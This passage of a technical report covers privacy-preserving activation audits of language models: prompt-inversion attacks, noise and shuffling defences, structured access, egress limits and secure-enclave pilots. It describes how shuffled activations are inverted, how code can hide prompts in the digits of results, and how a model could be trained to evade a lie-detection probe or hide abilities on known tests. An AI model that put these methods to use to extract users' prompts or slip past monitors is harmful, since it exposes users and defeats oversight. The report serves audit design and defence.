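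Compression also removes less information than you would expect from the smaller file size. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) found across ten models that projecting activations from $d$ dimensions down to $k$ shrinks the distances between them to roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$ of their original size. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 256 removes 94% of the data but reduces the distance between two prompts' activations by only about three quarters.

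### Rounding and shuffling

Rounding gives users almost no protection. When Dong and colleagues rounded Llama 3 8B's weights to eight or four bits, their trained inverter worked nearly as well as before. In all three models that Nikolaou and colleagues compared, the smallest distance between sampled prompts was larger with four-bit weights than at full precision. Audits still work after rounding, though. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes that detected false answers in three rounded models were at least 80% accurate on every natural-language test when they used the best layer.

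Shuffling rearranges the numbers within each activation, the order of the tokens, or both. A vector of 4,096 numbers can be ordered in an enormous number of ways, and the designers of three private-inference systems cited this as a reason to consider shuffled activations safe. Thomas and colleagues broke the defence in that preprint, whose conference version is *Hidden No More* (2025).

Their attack runs the model on candidate tokens, much as SipIt does, but sorts the numbers in each resulting vector and in the leaked vector before comparing them. If the right token produces (3, 1, 2) and the leaked vector is (2, 3, 1), both become (1, 2, 3) and match. Shuffling the tokens doesn't help much either. The attacker first identifies the one leaked vector that depends on a single token, then the one that depends on that token and one more, and so on. Against both kinds of shuffling at once, the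 attack recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts perfectly, depending on the model and layer. The tests used 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) reports a similar weakness in shuffled key-value caches. Shuffling $b$ items allows $b!$ orders, but the paper's attack reduces these to as few as $b$ distinguishable ones. For 16 items, that can mean as few as 16 orders rather than about 21 trillion. The paper recommends authenticated encryption instead.

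Shuffling is also a poor tradeoff for the auditor. Shuffling each activation differently breaks a linear probe, because the probe's weights are no longer applied to the right numbers. Using the same shuffle for the whole file keeps probes working, but the sorting attack works just as well against it. Shuffling the tokens does not change an average over them.

### How much noise an exact search survives

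Nikolaou and colleagues proved how much noise SipIt is certain to withstand. Suppose the attacker has already recovered the beginning of a prompt, $\pi$, and is looking for the token at position $t$. Write $a_t(\pi v)$ for the activation there if the next token is $v$. The gap is the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens:

$$\Delta_{\pi,t} = \min_{v \ne v'} \left\| a_t(\pi v) - a_t(\pi v') \right\|.$$

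If the noise moves every activation by less than half the gap at its position, SipIt recovers the entire prompt with probability one, because a point that moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour is still closer to where it started than to any neighbour.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ numbers has a length of about $s\sqrt{d}$, which is $64s$ at width 4,096. If the gap were 0.62, the noise would be longer than half the gap once $s$ exceeded $0.31/64$, or about 0.005. Rounding each number to the nearest 0.01 would not be enough, since it acts like noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003.

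A setting of 0.005 is not known to be safe. Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.62 between sampled prompts at the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but the gap in the theorem is between continuations of the same prompt. These differ only in their last token, so the gap could be much smaller than 0.62, and it changes from one position to the next.

More importantly, an attacker can still recover tokens when the noise passes the threshold, although recovery is no longer guaranteed. The noise points in a random direction and causes a wrong match only if it pushes the activation far enough towards a wrong token. For a wrong token at distance 0.62, that push has a standard deviation of $s$ and would have to exceed 0.31. At $s = 0.005$, this is 62 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice. Even if all of the roughly 128,000 other tokens were that far away, $s$ would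 have to reach about 0.07 before, on average, one of them matched better than the right token. An attacker could then use a language model to choose between the close matches.

### What noise does to trained inverters

Dong and colleagues tested four defences against their trained inverter, using mental health questions and the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%.

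| Defence | Strength | Attack | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | 8 or 4 bits | Nearly unaffected | Slightly lower at 4 bits |
| Dropout, which sets random entries of the activation to zero | 70% of entries or more | Similarity in meaning still above 70 out of 100 | Close to guessing |
| Gaussian noise in the input embeddings | Standard deviation up to 0.005 | Hardly affected | Hardly affected |
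| | 0.01 | Almost unaffected | Below 40% |
| | 0.05 to 0.1 | Stopped | Close to guessing |
| Laplace noise in the activations | $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$, with values limited to ±200 | As effective as before | Slightly lower |

An $\varepsilon$ of 5,000 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, since the bound it sets, $e^{5000}$, has more than 2,000 digits. The paper also prints the scale of the Laplace noise as $\varepsilon/\Delta$, but the standard formula is $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one input can change the result.

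Even at its weakest setting, the Laplace noise stopped Token Basis Selection, the attack that uses the model's weights. A developer who tested only that attack would conclude that noise works, although the inverter, which doesn't need the weights, could still read the same activations.

Thomas and colleagues had more success by combining defences. On Gemma 2 2B, embedding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left the recovered text very close to the original, with an overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also shuffled the activations, the overlap fell to 0.07, with no measurable loss on a general benchmark. They consider this a possible solution but warn that a better attack might succeed. In Dong and colleagues' test, the same amount of noise badly degraded Llama 3 8B's performance. The two tests used different benchmarks, but the models' embeddings probably also differ in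 size, so a noise level that suits one model may not suit another.

Bell searched for better-shaped noise, testing 1,536 kinds of Gaussian noise on a single activation per prompt. None combined even moderate privacy with moderate usefulness. With one design on Mistral 7B, an attacker who chose the closest match from 500 prompts was right only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other designs that disturbed the model's predictions equally. But an attacker who knew the shape of the noise could give less weight to the noisiest directions, and was right every time. Another design reduced the exact recovery of GPT-2 prompts from 94% to zero, but greatly reduced usefulness.

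Bell's alternative is to train a new kind of model from scratch that predicts from only a small part of its internal state. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, propose a less drastic change for models split between a user's computer and a server. They retrain the parts on the user's side, with a penalty on how much the activations reveal about the input, and report strong protection with little loss of performance. Either approach suits an audit only if the developer gives the changed model to all its users, because otherwise the auditor would be examining a model that nobody uses.

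### Whether the audit survives the noise

Most of these experiments measure how well the model itself works after the defence. In an audit, the developer can run the model normally and add noise only to the copy of the activations that the auditor receives, so the defence should be judged by whether the auditor's methods still work on that copy. Steering is unaffected if it takes place in the original model.

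A linear probe with a weight vector of length one turns the noise into a single error with standard deviation $s$, however wide the activation is. The probe keeps working as long as $s$ is small compared with the usual difference in score between, say, a lie and an honest reply. Averaging over 150 tokens makes the noise about 12 times smaller if it is independent for each token. Some level of noise might therefore keep the probe usable while preventing anyone from recovering individual tokens.

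There is little direct evidence on where that level might be. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced a probe's accuracy from 99% to 83% on Qwen3.5 0.8B. The probe read signals the researchers had planted in the activations, so a probe for lies could do better or worse.

Noise is worth using only if an inverter fails at a noise level where the probe still works, which a developer and an auditor can measure for their own case. They can start from the method in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which trained probes on clean activations, then added noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 10 to the test activations and recorded the smallest amount that pushed accuracy below 60%. An audit needs a much higher accuracy threshold than 60%. The auditor should also train the probe on noisy activations, since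 those are what the developer would provide. The developer can then train an inverter on the same noisy activations, using prompts written for the test.

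## Running the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers

An auditor can work with unaltered activations if they never leave the developer's servers. Under structured access, the auditor sends requests or code, the analysis runs on those servers, and only approved results leave. How well this protects users and the developer depends on which results the developer approves.

### From special logins to submitted code

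Toby Shevlane set out the idea of structured access in 2022, when OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 through an online interface without releasing its weights. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests giving researchers special logins with deeper access than paying customers have. It also notes that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and proposes that a neutral third party could decide instead. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, then asked what access researchers need for their work, so that they could be given that access and no more.

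An interface with fixed functions supports only the analyses its builders anticipated. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* (2023), from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, argues that if every auditor asks something different, the developer has to keep hiring engineers to add functions. OpenMined's alternative resembles the US government's research data centres, where a vetted researcher works at a secure computer, submits code to an analyst and leaves without the results. If the code passes review, staff run it and send the researcher the output.

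OpenMined's free program PySyft does the same remotely, and the Dailymotion study used it. In OpenMined's tutorial, an auditor uses PySyft to score a log of GPT-2's replies for toxicity, after trying the code on a mock log with the same columns but invented values.

The procedure would work for activations too, but an array of random numbers in the right shape would make a poor mock copy. It would reveal the model's depth and width, and the auditor couldn't use it to tell whether a probe works. Activations from an open model such as Olmo 3 7B would be a better stand-in. The auditor could write code that accepts any number of layers and any width, and the developer could run it on the real model without disclosing either.

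### Capturing activations in a running server

Companies run their models on inference servers, programs that keep many GPUs busy with requests from many users at once. vLLM is free and one of the most widely used. vLLM-Lens, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, adds activation capture and steering to it. The auditor includes an extra setting in an ordinary request to list the layers to capture. The plug-in then installs hooks, small pieces of code that copy a layer's output when the layer finishes running. Another setting supplies a steering vector and specifies the layers, token positions and strength at which to apply it.

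The difficult part is matching each activation to its prompt, because the server joins tokens from several requests end to end and processes them together for speed. Suppose the six-token prompt "My doctor thinks I have cancer" sits between a nine-token request and a four-token request. Each layer then produces a single list of 19 vectors, numbered 0 to 18, and the middle prompt's vectors are numbers 9 to 14. vLLM-Lens reads the boundaries and request IDs from the server and copies only that prompt's vectors.

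If the plug-in set the boundary one position too early, it would copy vectors 8 to 13. Vector 8 is the last activation of someone else's prompt and can contain information about all nine tokens in that prompt. The error would also harm the audit, because a probe would learn from activations paired with the wrong text. A developer can avoid the privacy problem by running audits on a separate copy of the model that handles no customers' requests. To check that the plug-in copies the right vectors, the auditor can send the same prompt alone and then alongside others, and compare the activations. They should match apart from small rounding differences.

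Long prompts and large models complicate this further, as the interpretability company Goodfire explains in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. The server cuts a long prompt into chunks, so the activations arrive in pieces, and the software has to work out each token's position in the original prompt. The model Goodfire used, Kimi K2 Thinking, has about a trillion weights and needed eight GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer. Goodfire copied the activations just after the GPUs had combined their parts, when every GPU holds the same vector. vLLM-Lens therefore saves the vector from only one GPU. Steering has to change it on every GPU, or the GPUs would continue with different versions.

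Goodfire captured one layer's activations for three billion tokens, enough to train a sparse autoencoder. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines could finish in six hours. The compressed file was about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Developers are unlikely to hand over a file like that, so an auditor who wants a sparse autoencoder for a large closed model will probably have to train it on the developer's servers. Running probes takes much less computation. In the UK institute's test, running three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with another trillion-weight Kimi model took under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

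Hooks can slow a server down considerably. To generate text quickly, vLLM records the GPU's instructions for one step and replays the recording for each new token. The replay skips the hooks, so vLLM-Lens turns recording off. McCann-Sayles and Verma report a test in which a task took 0.445 seconds with recording and 1.567 seconds with vLLM-Lens. With recording off and without vLLM-Lens, it took 1.589 seconds, so copying the activations added almost no time. *OrigaMI* (2026) reports a similar slowdown with two more flexible research tools. Steering a single layer raised the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens.

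Newer tools avoid most of this slowdown. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that makes activation capture part of the recording and slows generation only slightly. Speed is therefore a weaker reason than before for a developer to refuse activation access.

Capture can also change the model's output a little. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) tested capture points in Qwen3-0.6B, and most left the output identical to the last bit. Others caused small rounding differences, because saving an intermediate result can stop the software from merging two calculations. An auditor who wants to show that they examined the model customers use should ask for a comparison of its outputs with and without capture.

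### A menu of operations or the auditor's own code

vLLM-Lens offers a short menu. The auditor can copy the activations between layers or add a vector to them, and anything else means editing the plug-in. vLLM Hook puts the choices in a configuration file that lists the layers and token positions. Another component, the analyzer, can reduce the captured activations to an average or a probe's score before returning anything. For the lie-detection audit described earlier, the file would name one late layer and the reply's tokens, and the analyzer would return an average. A reviewer could check such a request in minutes.

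Running the auditor's own code is much more flexible. The auditor can train a new kind of probe or follow up a surprising result in a way nobody planned for. But the reviewer then has to work out everything the code might do, including what it might hide in an innocent-looking result. For example, the code might return a table of probe accuracies as 64-bit numbers, each with about 16 significant digits, of which a reader needs perhaps four. The other 12 digits can hold about 40 bits, enough for two tokens at 17 bits each, so a table of 500 accuracies could contain a complete 1,000-token prompt.

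*Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that this kind of risk remains inside a secure enclave, where code that no outsider has inspected could copy out all of a user's data. Encrypting the machine's memory doesn't prevent this if the program is allowed to send the data away.

| | Fixed menu | Auditor's own code |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Only after the developer adds them | Whenever a reviewer approves them |
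| Review | Mostly once, when the developer builds the menu | Every submission |
| Main way to leak | Combining permitted operations | Hiding data in the results |
| Secrecy of the audit's methods | Possible, since software can check requests | Difficult, since someone has to read the code |

A developer can combine the two by letting the auditor's code run freely inside a closed environment and restricting what comes out. *INTCC* (2026) proposes a system like this for confidential data. The analyst works interactively, while the sensitive data stay in a protected part of the system that tracks which results depend on them. Those results can leave only through approved "declassification functions". In an audit, one such function might return a probe's accuracy on at least 500 conversations, rounded to a whole percentage. The rounded accuracy has 101 possible values, so each release reveals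 less than seven bits of information, whatever code the auditor runs.

### Pour Demain's design for deep audits

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out a design that combines a menu with egress control, the checks on what may leave the servers. The design is meant for questions that auditors can't reliably answer from a model's outputs, such as whether the model is suppressing a capability, contains a covert mechanism or still has dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to remove. Pour Demain has begun to test the design.

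The developer supplies the model and the software that runs it, and the auditor supplies the test data and the code. Both agree on the computation, which runs inside a secure enclave. The code can access the model's internals only through an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of operations meant to provide useful signals without revealing the weights. Every result goes through an egress pipeline, which limits how much an auditor could extract.

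McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave platform for Pour Demain's test, say the interface permits four operations. Judging by the attacks on prompts and weights described earlier, each has its own risk.

| Operation | What an auditor can learn | What the developer has to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Whether the model represents something, such as being in a test | Inversion of users' prompts; matched inputs and outputs of a linear layer |
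| Steering | Whether that representation affects behaviour | Chosen inputs to a single block, which can reveal its weights |
| Expert-routing analysis | Which sub-networks handle a subject | Disclosure of how many experts the model has and uses |
| Input gradients | Which words an answer depends on | Faster inversion; gradients taken at other points in the model |

An input gradient measures how much an output score would change if each number in the input vectors changed slightly. It matters a great deal that the interface allows gradients only at the input. The model's last step is $z = Wa$, so the gradient of the score $z_k$ with respect to the final activation $a$ is

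$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a} = w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is row $k$ of the unembedding matrix. An auditor who could take gradients at that point would get one exact row of weights per request. At the input, the gradient combines the effects of every layer and is much harder to turn back into weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore depends on exactly where each operation is available, as well as on which operations are on the menu.

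The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, which distribute trust differently so that more developers will agree to take part. The choice depends largely on who runs the machines. If the developer runs them, the weights stay where they are, but the auditor needs proof that the right model is running. A neutral host makes tampering by either side less likely, but the developer must send it the weights and rely on the enclave to protect them. Few developers would agree to use the auditor's own machines.

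The paper calls the enclave hardware ready for production use, but describes the instrumentation interface as a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain has since used vLLM-Lens inside an enclave to examine GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, and has demonstrated the layer that controls access. The vLLM-Lens documentation covers two of the four operations, capture and steering, but not expert routing or input gradients.

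The test shows that an auditor can run these tools on a very large model in an enclave. It provides little evidence about leakage, because McCann-Sayles and Verma describe no attempt to smuggle data past the egress checks. The pilot facility the paper proposes would be a good place to try this.

### What a size limit protects

The simplest egress rule limits how many bytes may leave. Take a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, stored at 16 bits per number, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Its activations take up

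$$1{,}000 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

At 17 bits per token, the prompt itself fits in about 2.1 kilobytes, roughly 600,000 times less. A model of this shape has about 70 billion weights, as Llama 3.3 70B does, which take up 140 gigabytes. This is what a limit of one megabyte a day would allow:

| What leaves | Size | At one megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
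| All the weights | 140 GB | About 380 years |
| Every activation for one prompt | 1.3 GB | 3.6 years |
| One weight matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 | 134 MB | 134 days |
| One layer's activations for one prompt | 16 MB | 16 days |
| One averaged activation | 16 kB | 61 a day |
| The text of one prompt | 2.1 kB | About 470 a day |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 500,000 a day |

Over an audit of 20 business days, the limit would let 20 megabytes leave the developer's servers. That is only 0.014% of the weights, so they are very well protected, but it is enough to hold the text of about 9,400 prompts. The limit therefore hardly protects users at all, and it doesn't protect small secrets such as the model's width, which fits in two bytes.

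A lower limit wouldn't solve this. To keep even one prompt from leaving the servers, the developer would have to allow less than two kilobytes of output for the entire audit, or about 1,000 probe scores. Even that might not be enough, since a good language model can compress ordinary text to a fraction of 17 bits per token.

Activations are much larger than the text they come from, but their size doesn't protect the text. If the auditor's code runs next to the model, it can reconstruct the text there and send out only the recovered words. An audit of real conversations therefore needs to limit what its results can reveal about any one conversation, even if the results are small. For example, the developer can release counts over many conversations and add noise where the counts are small.

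### Questions that add up

Several harmless answers can amount to a harmful one. Suppose the auditor may submit any linear probe and receive its score for each conversation. If $\bar a$ is a conversation's averaged activation, the score of probe $i$ (leaving out the offset) is

$$s_i = w_i^\top \bar a.$$

The auditor chose $w_i$, so each score is one linear equation in the 8,192 unknown numbers of $\bar a$. With 8,192 independent probes, the auditor can solve for the whole vector, apart from rounding errors. Fewer probes still reveal information about it. In the lie-detection audit, the developer compressed each average to 256 numbers with a random matrix, and those numbers are the scores of 256 random probes. Allowing an unlimited series of probes therefore allows the auditor to export compressed activations. That may be fine for prompts the auditor wrote, but allowing it for users' conversations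 should be a deliberate decision.

An auditor can subtract counts, just like averages, to learn about an individual conversation. If two groups differ by one conversation, the difference between their counts shows whether the probe flagged it, even if both groups meet a minimum size. If the auditor's code can read the conversations, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million, which is enough to identify a rare diagnosis or an employer.

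For this reason, a limit on the number of requests is only a rough safeguard. The developer should fix the set of conversations in advance, refuse pairs of groups that differ by only a few members, and keep a running total of how much information it has released about each conversation. The total should cover all accounts and auditors, since two people could each ask half the questions and compare answers.

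To protect the weights, the interface should count tokens rather than prompts and evaluate requests for different layers together. An auditor who captures a linear layer's input on Monday and its output on Tuesday gets the same matched pairs as one who requests both at once.

### Logs, and the developer's view of the audit

A log makes these limits enforceable. It should record who made each request, which version of the code ran, which layers and conversations it used, and what data left the servers. A reviewer can then check whether releases that looked harmless individually reveal too much together, or spot attempts to recover a user's prompt token by token. The developer and auditor should each keep a copy, since they may disagree about what the auditor received if a leak is suspected. If every entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, neither side can rewrite the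 record without the other noticing.

Steering and submitted code can also alter a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, lists model manipulation and theft of intellectual property among the dangers. The safest course is to let the auditor work on a copy of the model that the developer deletes afterwards.

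The developer can see every request, which is a serious problem for the auditor. A log that protects users may also expose the auditor's test questions, which would spoil the test for later models. When Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of one of its Gemini models with hidden questions, it acknowledged that results deserve only limited trust if the model has already been exposed to the questions. The requests also reveal what the auditor suspects. If the auditor runs a new probe for sabotage and then asks to steer the same layer, the developer can roughly infer what the auditor has found before any report exists.

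The developer may also control the outcome. Beers and Toner noted in 2025 that in every deployment of OpenMined's workflow so far, the system's owner could reject any research question. They suggest that the law should require companies to cooperate with important research. In the PySyft tutorial, the developer sees the result before the auditor does. OpenMined acknowledges that its simplest arrangement requires the auditor to trust that the developer supplied the genuine data.

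Some of this can be fixed without special hardware. The developer can assign the reviews to staff who have no part in training models and are forbidden to pass the questions on. A neutral third party could approve requests, as GovAI suggested for uses of GPT-3. The auditor can save the most important questions for the last day, so that the developer at least can't prepare the audited model for them. With a fixed menu, software can check the layer, form and size of each result without anyone reading the prompts, and the prompts' text can be left out of the log.

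But the prompts still have to be readable on the server for the model to process them, so an administrator working for the developer could copy them. Preventing that requires a secure enclave, which may still expose the auditor's methods. In a 2024 trial by the UK institute and Anthropic, the enclave concealed the test questions from Anthropic, but Anthropic could read the evaluation code. *INTCC* proposes concealing the analysis as well, using a zero-knowledge proof that would show the developer that the analysis followed the agreed rules without revealing what it was.

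## Secure enclaves that keep both sides' secrets

A secure enclave hides the auditor's prompts and the developer's weights from the machine's administrator by encrypting them in memory. The processor also produces signed evidence of which software is running inside, so the developer and the auditor can each check what the software will do with their secrets before sending them.

### How an enclave works

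Suppose an auditor has 2,000 secret prompts and a developer has a model it won't share. They agree on a program that loads both, runs the prompts and returns one probe score for each. They must then make sure a rented machine runs only this program. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on a test of one of Google's models, explains how the hardware makes that possible.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into every chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

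When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. This key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who copied the memory would get only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk.

The machine loads its software in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the agreed program. Each layer measures the next one before handing over control, which means computing a hash of its code. A common way to combine the measurements is

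$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the code of layer $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes one character of the operating system, its measurement changes and so does every later one.

The chip then signs a report, called the attestation, which contains the measurements, a random number the auditor has just supplied, and a public key the enclave created at startup. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The auditor uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, where other programs on the machine can't read the data.

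A measurement is useful to the auditor only if they know which software produces it. The software therefore needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file and hence the same measurement. The auditor can compile the code or rely on someone else who has, since one honest person who gets a different measurement is enough to expose a substituted program.

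The auditor releases the prompts and the developer releases the weights only after every measurement matches. The program then runs, sends the 2,000 scores to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in most of these systems, says attestation is typically a single check at startup, so it doesn't slow down later requests.

The program and operating system have to be stripped down for this to work. If the enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and change the code, and the auditor would still have a valid report.

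### Extending the enclave to GPUs

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to include them in an enclave. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own enclave features. They receive encrypted data, decrypt it in private memory and encrypt the results before sending them out. A GPU without these features can instead become an extension of the processor's enclave.

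With an H100, the CPU usually has an enclave too. Software in the CPU's enclave decrypts the prompts and weights, then encrypts them again for the GPU, so the auditor has to check attestations for both devices. The GPU also has to switch off memory dumps and performance counters, which could reveal what the encryption hides. Nobody can attach a recording tool from outside, so the program that both sides approved must record any activations.

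### What both sides still have to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that could break the enclave's protection if it were faulty or malicious. Reproducible builds let outsiders check most of the software, but the lowest layers are closed code from Intel or AMD. *Double Blind Evals* accepts this closed code because the same companies' keys already sign the attestations. It adds that the code is identical for all customers, so the machine's operator can't install a special version to spy on one of them, and that an auditor can reject outdated versions.

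Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved firmware contains a backdoor, its measurement will still match the expected value. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes this point and adds that there is no scalable way to verify that a chip matches its published design. Manufacturers also differ in how much they let outsiders review. When the paper appeared, Intel's enclave modules were open source with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, while AMD's firmware was open but lacked basic documentation.

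According to *Double Blind Evals*, the company running the computers and the company that made the chips would have to work together to break an enclave's protection. That is reassuring when an auditor rents a machine from a cloud company with no stake in the audit, but less so when the developer owns the cloud.

### Why auditors need secrecy too

Most proposals for secure audits concentrate on the developer's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the auditor's matter just as much. Write $P_M$ for what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ for what it needs from the evaluator, with $P_E$ and $R_E$ for the evaluator. They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which

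$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing.$$

Activations are an example of the first conflict, since the evaluator needs them and the owner wants to hide them. The second conflict is less direct, because a developer rarely needs the test questions themselves but usually watches the evaluator to check that they keep to the agreed limits. An enclave can avoid this because both sides can approve the rules of the computation without seeing each other's data.

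Test questions can end up in training data even by accident. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept the fully private set away from commercial interfaces. Questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. A more serious risk than an inflated score is that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, on those particular tests, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns.

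Knowing an auditor's method can be enough for a developer to game the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software recognised an official emissions test from details such as the steering wheel's position and the vehicle's speed. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and still controls the model.

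If an auditor gives the developer a lie-detecting probe $w$ to run on live traffic, the developer could train the model to evade it. The model would still lie, but $w^\top \bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the reply's average activation, would stay low and the probe would miss the lies. Running the probe in an enclave would let the auditor use it on live traffic without revealing $w$ to the developer.

One argument for telling the developer more comes from Anthropic, which said after an early outside audit of one of its models that it could have helped the evaluators find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide most of this help by giving evaluators more information and access. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would stay more independent. This seems right for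 test questions and probes, but it is less clear for an activation audit, where the developer's engineers may be the only people who can explain an odd result.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried out the procedure in 2024 on material that wasn't secret. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

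A researcher wrote evaluation code against mock versions of the model and data, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The model and the data then travelled over encrypted connections to a Microsoft Azure enclave that combined an AMD processor with an H100. The enclave ran the model, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Reaching agreement took far longer than the 1 minute and 11 seconds participants spent waiting for the transfer, the computation and the results. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection.

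This tested coordination more than secrecy. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer of a closed model would want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warned that larger clusters could leak information through the timing of messages between GPUs.

### The 2026 tests of Gemini

The first tests with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's PySyft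 software managed the submissions and approvals.

The procedure resembled the 2024 trial, but this time the developer had code to hide as well as weights. This is a problem for an enclave because each side is supposed to read the code before trusting it. The solution in *Double Blind Evals* relies on the fact that even a very secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as matrix multiplication. A developer may want to hide the order in which its code performs these operations, but the operations themselves are not secret.

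The developer can therefore black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list allows adding two arrays, for example, but not opening a network connection. The auditor can't tell what the hidden code computes but can be fairly confident that it can't send the prompts out. An auditor can black out parts of its own code under the same kind of rule.

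This works better for hiding the developer's code than it would for hiding an auditor's analysis of activations. The developer's hidden code handles the prompts, but the answers go to the auditor, so the code has no obvious way to send the prompts back to the developer. An auditor's hidden code would handle activations and also produce the result the auditor receives, so it could pack activations into a table of scores. Restricting the code to a list of harmless operations wouldn't prevent this, because simple arithmetic is enough to copy one number into another.

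| | 2024 trial | 2026 test by AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed |
| Test material | Five rows of a public dataset | Unused private prompts |
| Hardware | H100 with an AMD processor, on Microsoft's cloud | One H100 with an Intel processor, on Google's cloud |
| Model code | Visible to the researcher | Partly hidden |
| Result | Model outputs, to the researcher | Model outputs, to AVERI |
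| Activations for the auditor | None | None |

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment, Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The tests therefore provide some evidence about the method, but not about how safe the model is.

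The two pilots also don't show that the method works for activations. They only ran prompts through a model and returned its outputs, which an auditor could already get through an ordinary interface. The enclave's contribution was to keep the prompts from the developer.

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges gaps in that protection. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so it kept some Google code that nobody outside the company could inspect or check against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because Google's private signing keys go into them. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

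*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but the technical details support a weaker claim. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the evidence, so AVERI still had to trust that Google hadn't tampered with any of them. The setup is still a clear improvement on an ordinary interface, where prompts arrive in plain text and might end up in training data by mistake. An auditor who suspects the developer of deliberate cheating should ask for another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

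Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than the computing overhead. *Double Blind Evals* puts that overhead at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's 2023 measurements rather than the Gemini tests. The next technical step is to use many GPUs at once, since the largest models don't fit on one.

### What activation capture costs inside an enclave

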